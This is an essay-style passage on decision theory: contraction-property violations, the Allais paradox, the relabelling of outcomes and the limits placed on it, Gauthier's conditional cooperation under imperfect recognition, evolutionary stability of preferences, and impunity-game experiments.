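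A guest offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium slices, she takes the small one. This violates the *contraction property*, which says that if someone chooses an option from a larger menu, she should still choose it from a smaller menu that contains it. No ranking of the three slices fits both choices. But she was being polite and leaving the largest slice for someone else. If we describe her options as "largest slice", "second-largest slice" and so on, her choices are consistent, because she takes the second-largest slice both times.

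In the other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the menu changes her mind about tea because she learns something about her host.

An option can also change because other people react to the menu. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a game in which one player picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

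| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Centre** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

The row player never does worse with Centre than with Bottom, so the column player expects Top or Centre. Against those two rows, Right is never worse than the other columns, and it earns her 1 against Centre, so she plays Right. The row player foresees this, plays Top and gets 2. If Centre is unavailable, the column player plays Middle, because it earns her 10 against Bottom and loses her nothing against Top. The row player therefore chooses Bottom, which yields 1 where Top would yield 0. He picked Top from the full menu but rejected it when the menu was just Top and Bottom, which violates the contraction property even though he sought the highest payoff both times. People usually make and keep commitments among others who react to them,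 so a consistent agent can easily look inconsistent in a record that lists only acts.

Dasgupta and colleagues think the real obstacle to refuting the maximization hypothesis is that we don't know which features of an option matter to the person choosing, rather than the hypothesis's logical form. They imagine a diner who orders beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. Her choices from the same menu seem to conflict if an observer ignores the weather, but not if the observer describes the options as "stew in cold weather", "stew in hot weather" and so on. An option has infinitely many features, and the diner's behaviour does not reveal which ones matter to her. So an apparent violation might mean that she is inconsistent, or only that we have described her options wrongly. For the same reason, choices that look consistent don't verify the hypothesis. To be certain, an observer would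 have to control every conceivable feature of the situation and know that they had done so.

### When is it fair to blame another assumption?

No experiment in any science meets that standard. Researchers test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as ones about their instruments, and when a prediction fails they can blame the hypothesis or any of the assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, and Mongin applies it to the theory of choice in *Duhemian Themes in Expected Utility Theory*. A defender of utility maximization can therefore say that the theory is no worse off than any other. Dasgupta and colleagues describe their result as an example of this general difficulty.

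The reply is fair when the defender says which assumption was wrong and we can check it independently of the choice it is supposed to explain. With the stew, we can look up the temperatures. If the diner orders salad during the next snowstorm, the weather was not the explanation. Hodgson imagines someone who switches from steak to fish after an alarming television report about mad cow disease. If the report is the reason, she should also avoid beef at the butcher's, and people who missed the programme should go on eating steak. But if the defender says only that something must have changed between the two dinners, the reply is unfair, because no observation could count against it.

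Hodgson makes a related point about Gary Becker, an economist who claimed to derive many testable predictions from standard assumptions about rationality. The predictions always depended on further assumptions, and Mark Blaug remarked that the rationality hypothesis "by itself is rather weak". Blaug is right, but a weak hypothesis can still contribute to a testable theory. If the predictions of utility maximization keep failing under different sets of plausible assumptions, we have growing reason to doubt it, although no single failure is decisive. Hodgson accepts that accumulated evidence can make people more willing to question the theory, but he denies that such evidence could ever falsify it.

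### The Allais paradox

Expected-utility theory makes a definite prediction once we decide that the outcomes are only amounts of money. According to Mongin (2018), the French economist Maurice Allais devised a test of it in 1952 and published it in 1953. He asked people to choose between *A* and *B*, and then between *C* and *D*. The amounts are in millions of francs.

| | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 0 |
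|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| **D** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose *A*, because it guarantees a fortune and *B* carries a small risk of getting nothing. They also choose *D*, because they will probably get nothing either way and *D* offers a far larger prize with almost the same chance of winning. Allais considered this pair of choices reasonable.

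No utility function for money fits both. Someone who maximizes expected utility prefers *A* to *B* only if

*u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.89 *u*(100) + 0.01 *u*(0).

If we subtract 0.89 *u*(100) from both sides and add 0.89 *u*(0), we get

0.89 *u*(0) + 0.11 *u*(100) > 0.90 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(500).

The left-hand side is now the expected utility of *C*, and the right-hand side is that of *D*, so anyone who prefers *A* to *B* must also prefer *C* to *D*. If 0 francs is worth 0 and 500 million is worth 1, choosing *A* over *B* requires 100 million to be worth more than 10/11, while choosing *D* over *C* requires it to be worth less.

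Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, says that many people undoubtedly have such preferences. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected-utility theory, made these choices himself, then decided they were a mistake and revised them. Allais meant his example as an argument about what is rational, and on that question the theory still has defenders. Segal (2023) holds that experiments can't nullify the appeal of the axiom that these choices violate. But anyone who sticks with *A* and *D* is a counterexample to the claim that people in fact maximize the expected utility of money.

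Stefánsson also describes a refutable consequence found by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that a risk-averse person, however rich she is, turns down a coin toss in which she would lose $10 or gain $11. The next $11 must then be worth no more to her than the last $10 she has. On this theory, risk aversion means that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, so each block of $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it. By the 220th extra dollar, the value of a dollar has fallen to about 3/20 of what it was. Any amount of money she could gain is therefore worth at most 11 times as much as the next $11. Each block below her present wealth is worth at least a tenth more than the block above it, so losing $88 would take away more than 12 times the value of the next $11. She must therefore refuse any coin toss in which she might lose $88, however large the prize.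 If she refuses the small bet at every level of wealth but would risk $100 on a coin toss to win a million, she isn't maximizing the expected utility of her wealth.

### "0 with regret"

Defenders of the theory can answer Allais by saying that the outcomes include more than money. We can represent all four lotteries as draws of one ball from an urn of a hundred.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
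|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **B** | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| **C** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **D** | 500 | 0 | 0 |

On balls 1 to 11, *A* pays the same as *C*, and *B* pays the same as *D*. On balls 12 to 100, *A* and *B* both pay 100, while *C* and *D* both pay 0. According to Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a choice between two options should not depend on what they have in common, so someone who picks *A* over *B* should pick *C* over *D*.

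But if you choose *B* and draw ball 11, you get nothing after giving up a guaranteed 100 million. With *D*, you would probably have ended up with nothing anyway. The defender therefore relabels *B*'s zero as "0 with regret" and leaves *D*'s zero alone. *B* and *D* now differ on ball 11, so the sure-thing principle no longer connects the two choices.

Let *r* be the utility of "0 with regret", on the scale where plain 0 is worth 0 and 500 million is worth 1. If 100 million is worth 0.9, then *D* beats *C* by 0.100 to 0.099, and *A* beats *B* as long as *r* is below −0.1, which seems a believable amount of regret. If 100 million is worth only 0.5, then *A* beats *B* only if *r* is below −4.5, which means the regret must be more than four and a half times as bad as winning 500 million is good. Since nobody has measured *r*, the defender can pick whichever value is needed.

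If *r* can take any value, all four combinations of choices are compatible with the theory. If the defender adds that regret is unpleasant, so that *r* is below 0, the theory rules out choosing both *B* and *C*, because a person who did so would have to prefer a zero with regret to a zero without it. The relabelled theory therefore keeps a little empirical content, but that content comes from the assumption about regret.

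Howard Raiffa, an early decision theorist, complained that on this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty as a description and as a guide to choice. The functions that reward an agent for whatever its policy prescribes are the extreme case of relabelling, because every history counts as a separate outcome.

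### Limits on relabelling

Philosophers have proposed three limits on when we may split one outcome into two, and Baccelli and Mongin review them using Lara Buchak's classification.

John Broome would allow the split only if the outcomes differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness is a sensible reason to care whether a slice of cake is the largest on the plate, so we may distinguish "the medium slice" from "the medium slice when it is the largest". James Dreier objects that a good reason need not be the agent's own reason. Suppose the guest took the small slice because she misjudged the sizes. We could still describe her as polite, and her choices would then look consistent even though she had made a mistake. If an observer can always supply a good motive in this way, they will never find a violation of the theory.

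Under the limit associated with Dreier, we may split an outcome only if the agent *actually prefers* one version to the other. He suggests asking her whether she does. That could work for the cake and the invitation to tea, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would work for the Allais paradox. Someone may well say that she avoided *B* for fear of regret, but it doesn't follow that she thinks of *B*'s zero and *D*'s zero as different outcomes, because fear of regret could affect her choice in other ways. The investigator has to establish both that she draws the distinction and that she ranks the two outcomes as the theory requires.

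A limit derived from Philip Pettit's work would allow the split only if the outcomes differ in properties the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate proposal, since such properties are her reasons for preferring one outcome to the other. If they had to choose, they would go by her actual preferences. They would use Broome's limit instead when questioning the agent is impractical or her reason is obvious, as it is when she learns about the cocaine.

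Whether we can test the theory depends on how we find out about these actual preferences. If our only evidence that someone prefers "0" to "0 with regret" is that she chose *A* and *D*, then we can relabel the outcomes to explain away any violation. We need to learn about the preference from something else she does or says. That may be hard, because some of the new outcomes can't be offered separately. For example, we can't give her "0 with regret at having passed up a sure 100 million" unless she could have had a sure 100 million.

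### Permitting a choice and implying it

Baccelli and Mongin raise objections that none of these limits would answer. One is that relabelling is often *incomplete*. Someone who chooses *A* and then draws ball 7 may regret missing 500 million. If regret counts as part of the outcome when it makes *B* worse, it should also count when it makes *A* worse, and the verdict then depends on how the two regrets compare.

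They also object that relabelling is *cut off from the rest of decision theory*, which already has formal theories of regret. On the minimax-regret rule, an agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Her largest regret is *u*(500) − *u*(100) with *A* and *u*(100) − *u*(0) with *B*. *C* has the same largest regret as *A*, and *D* the same as *B*, because regret compares what two options would have paid on the same ball. So if the rule favours *A* it also favours *C*, and it can't explain why anyone would choose *A* and *D*.

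Disappointment works differently, because it compares a prize with what the same lottery might have paid. *B* is worth 139 million on average and *D* only 50 million, so a zero is more disappointing in *B*. Baccelli and Mongin claim that a theory of this kind yields *A* and *D* if the agent looks only at the worst result of each lottery. That seems to be a slip, because by their own figures a zero is less disappointing in *C* (average 11 million) than in *D*, so the rule would favour *C*. But averaging over all the results can yield *A* and *D*. Suppose utility equals money, and each million by which a prize falls short of the average lowers its value by 1.09 million. *A* is then worth 100 million and *B* about 99.7 million, while *D* is worth 0.95 million and *C* about 0.33 million. (With these utilities, the reduction per million has to lie between about 1.08 and 1.11 million. A reduction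 that grows with the square root of the shortfall allows a wider range.) Their main point still holds, that a theory of disappointment can explain the choices only by giving up the sure-thing principle that the relabelling was supposed to save.

Baccelli and Mongin's remaining charge is *logical triviality*. With the new labels, the sure-thing principle is true of the Allais choices only because it no longer applies to them. They think the redescribed theory should imply that someone who prefers *A* to *B* also prefers *D* to *C*, not merely permit it. Otherwise, the redescription removes the counterexample without explaining it.

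Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, add an argument against the regret label itself. Suppose *B* and *D* each have two stages. In the first, the player has an 11% chance of receiving a ticket that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If she gets no ticket, she receives 100 million in *B* and nothing in *D*. The overall chances are the same as before. If she gets a ticket and it pays nothing, then in both versions she has just missed 500 million and would have had 100 million if she had chosen the safer lottery. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason for her to feel regret in one version but not the other. The theory treats a staged lottery as equivalent to a single draw with the same chances, so a defender can't keep the label for single draws only. Real people might still feel differently about the two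 versions, but an experimenter could find out whether they do.

The demand for an implication is hard to meet, but Baccelli and Mongin describe one case that comes close. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow. Daniel Ellsberg suggested that people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", apparently because they like to know the odds. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Later theorists separated uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out, and assumed that people maximize expected utility at each stage but combine the two stages in a non-linear way. For suitable values, the formula implies both choices. But this is a new theory, since the overall formula is no longer expected utility, and the outcomes are still sums of money.

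### "Having kept the agreement" as an outcome

The same demand applies to the conditional cooperator. Suppose it has agreed with a like-minded partner to cooperate, and it keeps the agreement for a payoff of 2/3 when it could have had 1 by defecting. A defender of expected-utility theory says that the outcomes were really "2/3, with the agreement kept" and "1, with the agreement broken", and that the agent preferred the first.

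By itself, this relabelling does not predict any further choice. Suppose defection would yield only 0.8 in the next game. One would expect an agent that turned down 1 to turn down 0.8 as well, but the theory can also accommodate defection, because "0.8, with the agreement broken" is a new outcome and nothing so far limits its utility.

This changes under the modest assumption that the agent prefers a higher payoff to a lower one among outcomes in which it breaks the agreement. It then prefers "1, broken" to "0.8, broken", and its earlier choice showed that it prefers "2/3, kept" to "1, broken". It must therefore keep the agreement when defection pays 0.8. This meets Baccelli and Mongin's demand, because the earlier choice and the theory together imply the later one. An agent that refused to defect for 1 and then defected for 0.8 would refute the redescription.

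A defender who assigns a number to the value of keeping the agreement can also predict choices under risk. Suppose the agent keeps agreements when doing so lowers its payoff by 0.4 but breaks them when it would lower its payoff by 0.5. If each unit of payoff adds one unit of utility, keeping an agreement is worth between 0.4 and 0.5 to the agent. Suppose also that it must honour an agreement by sending a payment through an unreliable courier, and that it loses the money whether or not the payment arrives. The most it should give up to raise the chance of delivery from 90% to 100% is between 0.04 and 0.05. The same limit should apply to raising the chance from 50% to 60%, because expected utility gives equal weight to each tenth of probability. If the agent gives up far more for certainty, it has made an Allais-type choice about agreements instead of francs. The defender could relabel the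 outcome again ("kept, without having taken any risk with one's word"), but the new label would need its own support.

A rival description of the agent comes from a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, discussed by Baccelli and Mongin, in which a norm first rules out some options and the agent then chooses among the rest. For the conditional cooperator, the norm would rule out defecting against a partner who keeps agreements, but would rule out nothing against a known defector. Both descriptions fit the original dilemma, but an agent that puts a fixed value on keeping agreements will defect if the gain is large enough, while an agent bound by a strict norm will cooperate however large the gain.

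Sen would object to putting commitment into the utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests giving a person separate rankings for her narrow self-interest, her interests including her sympathy with others, and her commitments, which may require her to act against both kinds of interest. A single number for "2/3, with the agreement kept" doesn't distinguish someone who enjoys keeping her word from someone who keeps it reluctantly. An observer who only wants to predict choices can ignore this difference as long as the two people choose alike.

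We may add the outcome only if evidence from outside the choice we want to explain supports it. Broome's limit is easy to satisfy here, since keeping one's word is a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. But Dreier's objection applies, because the agent might cooperate out of habit or because it has misread the payoffs. To check this, we can remove the agreement while keeping the payoffs and the partner the same, or have the partner release the agent from it. An agent that cares about having kept agreements should then defect. We can also look at choices in which cooperation is not at stake, such as whether the agent turns down agreements that it might later be unable to keep, or pays to be released from one that it could simply break. If the agent is a person, we can ask her beforehand whether she would mind having broken her word even if nobody found out.

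Evidence of this kind could even support an outcome that looks absurd, such as "having cooperated on a Tuesday", which nobody would ordinarily accept as an explanation of why someone cooperates only on Tuesdays. Suppose she also pays to have her games moved from Wednesday to Tuesday, and pays more when there are more games to move. These choices are separate from the ones we set out to explain. They would show that she values cooperating on Tuesdays, and we could use this to predict what she will do next.

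## What does policy-level maximization predict about which commitments survive?

On the payoff-restricted reading, agents' policies maximize a material payoff that we name in advance, so we should be able to predict which commitments last. Suppose policies spread when they yield higher payoffs than rival policies, either because people copy them or because the agents who follow them leave more offspring. A commitment should then become common where it raises the payoff of those who make it and die out elsewhere. In the running example, conditional cooperators did better than defectors as long as they could meet other conditional cooperators. But we assumed that players read each other's policies without error, and the prediction changes once they make mistakes.

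### How often can a cooperator afford to be fooled?

Gauthier describes real people as "translucent", meaning that others can tell what they are disposed to do more reliably than by guessing, but not every time. Whether conditional cooperation is advantageous then depends on how translucent people are and how many cooperators there are.

Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two conditional cooperators recognize each other, and *q* the chance that a defector fools a conditional cooperator. Two conditional cooperators who fail to recognize each other both defect. A defector who fools a conditional cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0.

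Mutual defection pays 1/3, so we can count gains and losses from there. A conditional cooperator meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they cooperate and each gains 1/3. It meets a defector with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* it loses 1/3. Its average payoff is therefore

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A defector gains 2/3 each time it fools a conditional cooperator, so it averages

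1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first is larger when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

If half the population cooperates conditionally, *p* must be more than three times *q* for cooperators to do better than defectors. When *p* is 0.8 and defectors fool cooperators 20% of the time, cooperators average 0.433 and defectors 0.400. At 30%, cooperators average 0.417 and defectors 0.433.

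| Share of conditional cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* = 0.8, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.38 |

Solving for *r* gives *r* > *q*/(*p* − *q*) when *p* is larger than *q*. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, conditional cooperators spread if they make up more than a third of the population and dwindle if they make up less. Two towns whose people judge character equally well could therefore end up with very different habits if one starts above that threshold and the other below it. If *p* is no more than twice *q*, conditional cooperation declines even where nearly everyone practises it.

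The payoff from exploitation also matters. If exploiting a cooperator yielded 2 instead of 1, a defector would gain 5/3 from each success, and with *r* at 0.5, *p* would have to be more than six times *q* for keeping agreements to be the better policy. A population with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2 would keep its agreements if exploitation yielded 1, but would gradually stop keeping them if it yielded 2.

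These predictions could turn out to be false. If someone measured *r* at 0.5, *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.3, and conditional cooperation kept spreading at the original stakes, that would be evidence against the payoff-restricted reading.

The formula ignores accidental exploitation, which Franssen (1994) adds to Gauthier's model in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. This can happen when one conditional cooperator recognizes another without being recognized in return. Suppose each recognizes the other independently with probability 0.8. If they cooperate only when recognition is mutual, they do so 64% of the time and average 0.547. If each instead cooperates whenever it recognizes the other, they average 0.6. Accidental exploitation raises the average here because the exploiter's 1 and the victim's 0 average 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 each gets from mutual defection. If the victim's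 loss were larger, accidental exploitation could lower the average.

Franssen also argues that Gauthier has not shown constrained maximization to be a rational strategic choice, since his argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The threshold does take *r* as given, whereas rational players would each base their choices on what the others were about to choose. This is a serious objection to Gauthier's claim about rationality, but it matters less for a forecast about survival, because the share of cooperators at any moment is a fact about the population, whatever led its members to cooperate or not.

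### Evolving preferences

Conditional cooperators in this model follow a rule. Economists have also studied agents who choose freely according to preferences that evolve. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this "indirect evolutionary approach" in 1992. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published a very general version in 2007. Herold and Kuzmics adopted that version with one change in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (2009).

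In the 2007 model, randomly matched pairs from a large population play a game with fixed material payoffs. Each player has a utility function over the outcomes, which may be unrelated to those payoffs, and picks the act that ranks best by it, given what the player expects the other to do. With some probability, called the observability, a player sees its partner's utility function before acting. Otherwise it learns nothing. Players with higher material payoffs then pass on their preferences more often. An outcome is stable if a small group of newcomers with different preferences can't do better than the incumbents.

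Every agent in this model chooses each act to maximize its own utility, like MacIntosh's agent who comes to value cooperation. Material payoff affects only which preferences become common. The model therefore separates an agent's preferences from the material payoff they produce, and that payoff can be measured without knowing the preferences.

When players can fully observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would make both players better off if both adopted it. Suppose everyone defects, and newcomers arrive who defect against the incumbents but cooperate with each other, a strategy known as the secret handshake. If newcomers make up 5% of the population, their average payoff is 0.35 and the incumbents' is 0.333, so the newcomers spread and universal defection is unstable.

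Efficiency is necessary for stability but may not be sufficient, so cooperation could still be unstable. Suppose the incumbents prefer to cooperate whenever their partner's chance of cooperating is at least 1/2. A newcomer who is indifferent to all outcomes might cooperate 60% of the time. The incumbents would still cooperate with it, so its average payoff against them would be 0.8, more than the 2/3 they get from each other.

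The incumbents can close this gap by cooperating only with partners who are certain to cooperate, since no newcomer can then get more than 2/3 from them. But an expected-utility maximizer can follow this policy only if it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner is certain to cooperate. Its expected utilities change continuously with the partner's chance of cooperating, so if it prefers to defect at the slightest doubt, it can't strictly prefer to cooperate when there is no doubt. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can thus survive full observability, but with these preferences it depends on that indifference.

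With no observability, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Every strict equilibrium, in which a player would do worse by switching alone, is stable. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, and it is strict. Cooperators can't survive because a defector looks just like them and gets a payoff of 1 against each of them.

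Partial observability can leave the prisoner's dilemma without a stable outcome. Suppose players see each other's preferences perfectly, but only 1% of the time. Universal defection isn't stable, because newcomers who cooperate only when they recognize one another do slightly better than the defectors and lose nothing when they meet one. Universal cooperation isn't stable either, because a defector would nearly always go unnoticed. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, attribute this kind of instability to a tension between what stability requires when preferences are visible, which is efficiency, and what it requires when they are hidden, which is equilibrium.

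The result depends on the glimpses being perfect. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that every strict equilibrium is stable if the signals are almost uninformative, no matter how often players receive them. For example, a signal might read "fellow newcomer" for 51% of newcomers and 49% of incumbents. Newcomers who cooperated whenever they saw it would give away 1/3 in about half their meetings with defectors and get nothing back.

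| What players can see | Mutual defection | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's preferences, always | Unstable | Can be stable, given suitable preferences |
| Each other's preferences, very rarely but perfectly | Unstable | Unstable |
| A nearly worthless signal, however often | Stable | Unstable |
| Nothing | Stable | Unstable |

These forecasts assume that people meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude in their survey of the field, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that evolution favours pure material self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If people with rare preferences meet each other unusually often, perhaps because families stay in the same valley, selection favours preferences that include a "Kantian" concern for what would happen if others acted in the same way. In the running example, let *a*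 be the chance that a rare unconditional cooperator meets another one. The cooperator's average payoff is 2*a*/3 and a defector's is about 1/3, so the cooperator does better when *a* is above 1/2, without having to recognize anyone. An observer who finds cooperation among strangers with hidden preferences should therefore check who meets whom before concluding that the theory has failed.

The economist von Widekind extended the approach in 2004 to preferences that violate expected-utility theory. A player's utility can then be any function of the two players' mixed strategies, not just an average over outcomes. An agent can therefore strictly prefer to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, and strictly prefer to defect if there is any doubt. No expected-utility maximizer has both preferences. The agent gives special weight to certainty, much as Allais's subjects do, so it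 can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without being indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A policy could then earn a very high average material payoff even though the agent who follows it violates the axioms of expected-utility theory. Evidence for maximization at the level of policies is therefore not necessarily evidence that the agents' own preferences satisfy those axioms.

### Too many commitments can survive

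The predictions become much weaker if agents can make their commitments depend on the commitments of others. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies games in which each player first chooses a "commitment device" that acts on the player's behalf. Each device's action depends on which device the other player has chosen.

One of their examples is a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer or do without one, so the commitments are voluntary. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 2/3 on our scale. A spouse who switched to a tough lawyer would get 1/3, because the other spouse's lawyer would become aggressive too.

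A commitment device has to respond to the other device rather than to the act that device chooses, because otherwise the commitments may contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-person game there is a set of voluntary devices whose equilibria yield every feasible payoff that is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the running example, that minimum is 1/3. Both players can get 2/3 in equilibrium, or both can get 1/3, but the payoffs can also be unequal. If both players cooperate 60% of the time, and the first defects while the second cooperates the rest of the time, the first averages 0.8 and the second 0.4. If either player chooses any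 other device, its partner's device defects, and it gets at most 1/3. The second player therefore does better by accepting 0.4 than by switching devices.

The players need a way to draw lots that neither can rig. Each could pick a device that carries a number from 1 to 5. The devices add the two numbers and divide by 5, and two of the five possible remainders lead to the lopsided outcome. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't change the odds. Kalai and colleagues use joint lotteries like this in their proof.

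Kalai and colleagues say that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. They leave the question of which ones are natural to future work, perhaps in psychology. Until someone answers it, the theorem shows that commitment can benefit the players, but doesn't predict whether the split will be even or lopsided.

Herold and Kuzmics reach a similar result for evolved preferences. They change the 2007 model only by letting an agent's preferences over outcomes depend on its partner's preferences. They do this because experiments show that people respond differently to the same wage or offer depending on the intentions they see behind it. With this change, stable outcomes no longer have to be efficient.

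Suppose the incumbents cooperate with each other 40% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.467, and want to minimize the payoff of anyone with different preferences. Newcomers who use the secret handshake get 2/3 from each other but only 1/3 from the incumbents, who recognize them and defect. The newcomers do better than the incumbents only if they make up more than two-sevenths of the population. A smaller group dies out, even though a population that always cooperated would have a higher average payoff.

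The same argument works for any other rate of cooperation above zero. Herold and Kuzmics prove that if observability is high enough, any symmetric outcome that gives each player more than the individually rational minimum can be stable, even by a very demanding standard. They conclude that the approach then has "almost no predictive power" about outcomes beyond that minimum. In the running example, the minimum doesn't narrow the predictions at all, because two players who cooperate at the same rate always average at least 1/3. Adding preferences that violate expected-utility theory doesn't change their result.

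How high observability must be depends on the game. In the running example, suppose the incumbents always cooperate with each other and with anyone whose preferences they can't see. A defector then gets 1 when it goes unseen and 1/3 when it is seen. It averages less than the incumbents' 2/3 only if they see it more than half the time. Gauthier's threshold is the same for a population almost entirely of conditional cooperators. *p*/*q* must exceed 2, where *p* is 1 and *q* is the chance of going unseen.

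The model leaves the amount of cooperation open but predicts that agents will treat different partners differently. Herold and Kuzmics show that preferences which ignore the partner's type can never meet their standard of stability, and that in many games they can also disappear through random drift. For example, in a population of cooperators with preferences over outcomes only, a variant might appear that behaves identically but would adore a third type of agent that doesn't yet exist. Nothing selects against this variant, so it could replace the original population by chance. If the third type then appeared, it could defect against the variant agents and earn nearly 1 from each of them, while they earned 2/3 from each other.

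One of their extensions gives a reason for caution when testing commitments in a laboratory. If agents play many different games, a stable disposition only has to do well on average, and in some games it may even earn less than the individually rational minimum. An observer who recorded only those games would see only losses.

### What narrows the range?

One way to get sharper forecasts is to limit the preferences that can evolve. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, discuss a well-studied game in which two players each choose a level of effort. If they choose *x* and *y*, the first player's payoff is *x*(*κy* + *m* − *x*), where *m* is a positive constant, and the second player's payoff is the same with *x* and *y* swapped. Each player's effort helps the other if *κ* is positive and harms the other if *κ* is negative.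 Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that if each player's utility is its own payoff plus some weight times the other's payoff, and both players know the weights, then the only evolutionarily stable weight is *κ*/(2 − *κ*).

If *κ* is 1/2, the stable weight is 1/3, so each player values a gain to the other at a third of an equal gain to itself. An altruist works harder, and its partner, who can see this, finds it worthwhile to work harder too. With *m* at 1, each gets 0.469, compared with 0.444 for two selfish players. If *κ* is −1, the stable weight is −1/3. A spiteful player also works harder, but its partner responds by working less, which is why spite spreads. Once everyone is spiteful, each gets 0.094, compared with 0.111 for selfish players. The model thus predicts altruism where effort helps others and spite where it harms them, as well as the strength of each. Finding altruists where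 effort harms others would count against the model.

Heifetz and colleagues explain why such departures from self-interest are common. A slight bias does its owner almost no direct harm, because the owner's acts remain close to the best ones. But other players respond to the bias, and their response can affect the owner considerably. Heifetz and colleagues predict where a population will end up by treating the choice of a disposition as a game. In some cases, only one disposition remains after we repeatedly delete any that does worse than some alternative whatever dispositions it meets. The population then converges on the remaining disposition from any starting mix that includes every disposition. This is more useful for prediction than a stability result, which shows that a population will stay where it is but not that it would get there.

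The precision comes from assuming that dispositions vary along a single scale, such as from spite to altruism, and that each pair of dispositions leads to exactly one equilibrium. When Herold and Kuzmics drop the first assumption, almost everything becomes stable again.

DiGiovanni and colleagues object that these models leave out an obvious competitor, the agent that commits to a fixed act whatever its partner is like. When they add such agents, altruism and spite are no longer the only stable dispositions. They propose to narrow the range again by reducing a policy's payoff according to the effort needed to learn it and carry it out. Working out a partner's best response presumably takes more computation than always doing the same thing. If that extra computation reduces the payoff at all, then in a single game the only stable policy is to play the equilibrium of the original game, with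 no altruism or spite.

Suppose, for example, that checking who one's partner is in the prisoner's dilemma lowers an agent's payoff by 0.02. In a population of conditional cooperators, each gets 2/3 − 0.02. An agent that cooperates with everyone skips the check and gets 2/3, so unconditional cooperators spread, and defectors can then exploit them. A few conditional cooperators also can't get established in a population of defectors, because they lose 0.02 in every meeting and rarely meet each other. For the same reason, complexity costs hinder the secret handshake, which requires newcomers to imitate the incumbents and also to recognize each other.

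But few agents play only one game. Keeping a fixed rule for each situation gets harder as the situations multiply, while a general concern for others can cover all of them. In numerical experiments with several games, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that the population converged on other-regarding preferences again once they set a large enough penalty on rules specific to one game. So if we know how varied an agent's dealings are and how large the penalty for separate rules is, we can predict whether it will have a fixed habit or a general concern. But if we choose the penalty after seeing the behaviour, we are no better off than the defender who infers the value of keeping faith from each act of cooperation.

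### Refusing money when nobody will know

The models predict that a commitment survives only if other people observe it at least some of the time, so experimenters have looked at what people do when they have no audience. The impunity game is like the ultimatum game, except that the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses. Suppose he offers 2 out of 10. By refusing, the responder turns a split of 8 and 2 into one of 8 and 0, so she loses money, doesn't punish him, and makes the result less equal. He might still learn from her refusal that she is angry. In the private impunity game he can't, because he never finds out whether she refused.

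Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, compared the ultimatum and impunity games in three experiments. In the ultimatum game, 60–70% of responders rejected unfair offers. In the impunity game, 30–40% did, and the rate was similar when the rejection was private. Yamagishi and colleagues think emotions such as anger serve as commitment devices, because an angry person disregards the immediate consequences and over time earns a reputation as someone it is unwise to cheat.

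Two other studies found that people refuse offers in games where the proposer loses nothing or never learns of the refusal. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, fifteen participants played ten rounds during brain imaging and rejected about 45% of unfair offers. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* found a private rejection rate significantly above zero and a higher rate in public.

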